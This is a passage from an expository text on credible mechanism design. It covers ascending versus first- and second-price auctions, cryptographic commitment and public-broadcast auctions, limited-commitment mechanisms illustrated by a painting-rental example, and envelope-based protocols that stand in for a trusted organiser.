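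The argument fails if the reserve is too low. Suppose the reserve is 2 and Ben quits at 3. The seller can stop there and earn 3, or pretend that Ben is still bidding until the price reaches 5. Ann's value is at least 5 with probability 5/7, so pretending earns about 3.57 on average.

Akbarpour and Li also prove that the ascending auction is the only optimal auction that is both credible and strategy-proof. The result assumes that values are discrete, that the seller breaks ties by a fixed order, and that a seller with only a take-it-or-leave-it offer left to make does so in a single step. In an ascending auction, all of Ann's types that could still win give the same answer, "I'm in", until the only remaining question is whether she accepts a fixed price. In any other strategy-proof format, these types at some point answer differently while the price can still change, and the seller can sometimes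 use Ann's answer to charge her more.

| Optimal auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

An organiser can therefore have any two of these properties but not all three. Applying the revelation principle to the ascending auction gives the second-price auction, which has the same outcomes but is not credible. So an organiser whom agents do not fully trust must consider more than direct mechanisms. An ascending format is too slow for advertising auctions that must finish in milliseconds. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, note that major advertising exchanges have switched from second-price to first-price auctions because their customers wanted transparency.

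In the ascending auction, the seller's incentive to follow the rules is weaker than the bidders' incentive to be honest, because following the rules is best for the seller only if the bidders are honest. If Ann were sure to stay in until 10 and Ben quit at once, the seller would gain by inventing bids. In a first-price auction, following the rules is best for the seller whatever the bidders bid, but the bidders have no dominant strategy. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, shows that, apart from some very coarse sets of values, no optimal auction gives both sides a dominant strategy.

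When bidders draw their values from different distributions, an optimal ascending auction may require Ann to bid 100 to beat Ben's bid of 50. The same proof shows that the seller still does best by following the rules, even though it might seem better to cheat and accept 90 from Ann.

The 2018 paper also considers a planner who wants to provide a public good exactly when it is worth its cost, but slightly prefers to collect more money. Under mild conditions, every static protocol that does this in dominant strategies gives the planner a safe deviation that never hurts the planner and sometimes helps. With two agents, a sequential protocol can do the same without such a deviation. The planner asks Ann to accept a rising price for the good and offers Ben a falling payment for going without it. If Ann refuses, the planner does not provide the good and pays Ben the current offer. If Ben refuses,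 the planner provides it and Ann pays the last price she accepted. Akbarpour and Li leave open whether anything similar works for three or more agents.

### Sealing the bids with cryptography

The choice between the three properties assumes that the organiser controls all communication and that agents cannot verify anything. Ferreira and Weinberg relax the second assumption with a *cryptographic commitment*. A bidder sends a code that reveals nothing about her bid. She can later reveal the bid, but she cannot change it.

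Their auction has two rounds. Everyone first sends a locked bid, which the seller forwards to all the others. Everyone then opens their bid, and the seller forwards these too. The seller can still submit locked bids under false names and open only the useful ones. Suppose Ann is the only real bidder, her value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the reserve is 1. An honest seller earns 1, but a dishonest one can submit a false bid of 2. If Ann bid 2, the seller opens the false bid, and Ann wins the tie and pays 2. If she bid 1, the seller leaves the false bid locked, and she pays 1. The dishonest seller's average revenue is 1.5.

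Ferreira and Weinberg fine whoever fails to open a bid and give the fine to the winner. Cancelling the auction instead would let anyone sabotage it by leaving a bid locked. With a fine of 1, the dishonest seller earns 2 when Ann's value is 2 and nothing when it is 1. The average is 1, so the seller no longer gains from the false bid.

How large the fine must be depends on how likely very high values are. If f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never falls as v rises, as with evenly spread values, a fine equal to the optimal reserve is enough for any number of bidders. But if a value is at least x with probability 1/x, every price from 1 upwards earns 1 on average, and no fine is enough. The seller can submit many false bids spaced very far apart and open only those below the real bid. Each false bid then adds almost 1 to average revenue, as a separate sale would, and the seller pays a fine so rarely that its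 size hardly matters. For distributions in between, Ferreira and Weinberg use a fine that grows with the number of bidders, and can only make the gain from cheating small, not eliminate it.

*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023) covers these intermediate distributions by also removing the seller's control of communication. Bidders post their messages on a public channel, such as a blockchain, where the seller can add messages but cannot delete, delay or alter anyone else's. The paper uses locked bids on such a channel to construct a two-round auction that is optimal and credible.

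These guarantees depend on a commitment scheme that the seller cannot break. Ferreira and Weinberg also use "strategyproof" for an auction in which honesty is only an ex post equilibrium. If a bidder plans to leave his bid locked when he receives one particular code from Ann, she might do better by sending that code than by committing to her true value. Akbarpour and Li add that the digital infrastructure costs money and that bidders still have to believe it works as the seller says.

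### An organiser who cannot promise later decisions

A seller in Akbarpour and Li's model promises a complete set of rules and can break them only in secret. Sometimes everybody knows that the organiser cannot make such a promise. Suppose a gallery rents a painting to Ben for one year and will set the second year's rent only when that year begins. The painting is worth 3 a year to him with probability 2/3, and 1 a year otherwise.

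If Ben honestly reports a value of 3, the gallery will charge him 3 in the second year and he will gain nothing that year. If he reports 1 instead, the gallery will charge him 1 in the second year and he will gain 2. To make him honest, the gallery must give him a gain of 2 in the first year. It can best do this by offering him the first year at a rent of 1 if he reports 3, and refusing to rent to him that year if he reports 1. The gallery's expected revenue is then 2/3 × (1 + 3) + 1/3 × 1 = 3.

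The gallery earns more if Ben sometimes lies. Suppose it charges 3 in the first year, and Ben, when his value is 3, accepts with probability 3/4 and otherwise claims that his value is 1. After hearing "1", the gallery thinks there is a one-in-three chance that his value is really 3. Rents of 3 and 1 then both bring in 1 on average, so the gallery is willing to charge 3. When his value is 3, Ben gains nothing whether he accepts or lies, so he is willing to choose randomly between them.

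| Arrangement | Expected revenue over two years |
|---|---|
| Ben is always honest, and the gallery sets the second rent later | 3 |
| Ben sometimes lies, and the gallery sets the second rent later | 3.5 |
| The gallery commits in advance to a rent of 3 in both years | 4 |

Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed in 2001 that an organiser who can depart from the protocol and faces a single agent can still use a mechanism in which the possible messages are the agent's types, at least for outcomes where neither side could gain without the other losing. Reporting her true type is one of the agent's best choices, and she does so with positive probability. She may sometimes lie, however, because if she were always honest, the organiser would learn her type and use it against her. In a companion paper, they found that this weaker version of the revelation principle fails with two or more agents.

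*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018; journal version 2022) restores honest reporting for a single agent by making what the organiser learns part of the mechanism. In the rental example, Ben could report to a machine that the gallery cannot look inside. If he reports 1, the machine announces "low". If he reports 3, it announces "high" with probability 3/4 and "low" otherwise. Ben can now always report honestly, and the gallery learns exactly what it learned when he sometimes lied.

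Doval and Skreta prove that mechanisms which specify both the outcome and what the organiser learns can reproduce any equilibrium between an organiser and a privately informed agent. The organiser then looks for the best such mechanism in which the agent is willing to tell the truth and take part, as usual, and the organiser's later decisions are optimal given what the mechanism has revealed. The last condition limits the machine in the example. If it announced "high" with probability 0.8 after a report of 3, then "low" would leave only a 29% chance that Ben's value was 3. The gallery would respond to "low" by cutting the second rent to 1, so Ben would claim a value of 1 to guarantee the lower rent.

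The difficulty is called *time inconsistency* because the plan that is best at the start is no longer best later. The gallery would like to promise a rent of 3 in both years, but if Ben refused to pay 3 in the first year because his value was 1, it would want to lower the rent for the second. Doval and Skreta (2019), in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, formally connect this problem to that of a person who will later want something different, and use the solution of one to solve the other. Their method also covers sellers who can keep making new offers indefinitely.

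### Replacing the organiser with envelopes

If the agents can meet in one room, they may not need to trust an organiser. They could seal their bids in envelopes and open them all in public, but everybody would then learn everybody's bid. *Perfect Implementation of Normal-Form Mechanisms* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2007) shows how to avoid both the need for trust and the loss of privacy for any sealed mechanism with finitely many messages and outcomes.

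They require that each agent's strategies in a replacement match her strategies in the sealed mechanism one for one, with the same outcomes, and that no group of agents learn more about the others than the outcome itself reveals. The first requirement rules out, for example, letting two of ten bidders collect the bids and announce the result, with a fine for everyone if the two announcements differ. Those two could agree to ignore the other eight, which creates an equilibrium that the original auction does not have.

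The procedure has three stages:

1. **Entering the reports.** Each agent enters her report as a string of binary digits. For each digit, she takes two sealed ballots, holds them behind her back, and returns them in the same order or swapped. Nobody else can tell which she did.
2. **Computing the outcome.** The agents represent each digit by five envelopes containing the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. By shuffling envelopes in a ballot box and opening some of them, they can combine two hidden orders into a third without learning any of them. Repeating a few such operations is enough to compute any outcome rule.
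3. **Revealing the outcome.** They open only the envelopes that contain the result.

An agent makes a real choice only when she decides whether to swap two ballots, and both choices look the same to everyone else. Every other step is fixed in advance. This prevents agents from signalling to each other or reacting to reports, the behaviour that destroyed dominance when they reported openly in turn. In a second-price auction run this way, honest bidding is still a dominant strategy, though not an obviously dominant one, and there is no seller who can invent a bid of 9. The protocol also keeps every other equilibrium of the sealed auction, including the bad ones.

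The number of steps grows only in proportion to the length of the mechanism's description, but it is large for a procedure people carry out by hand. Entering the reports takes 15 steps per digit, so two bidders with eight-digit reports need 240 steps before the computation begins.

The guarantee depends on several physical assumptions. Envelopes must look identical, hide their contents completely and resist tampering. Larger envelopes must hold up to five smaller ones in a fixed order. The ballot box must shuffle at random, in a way that nobody can observe or predict. All the agents must be able to watch every public step and track each envelope on the table, but they must not see what someone does behind her back. There, she must only be able to swap the two ballots or leave them alone.

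An agent cannot block the procedure by refusing to act. Anyone, even an untrusted outsider, can carry out the public steps in full view, and failing to swap two ballots counts as leaving them in order. But the envelopes only determine the outcome, so someone must still make the winner pay and the owner hand over the painting.
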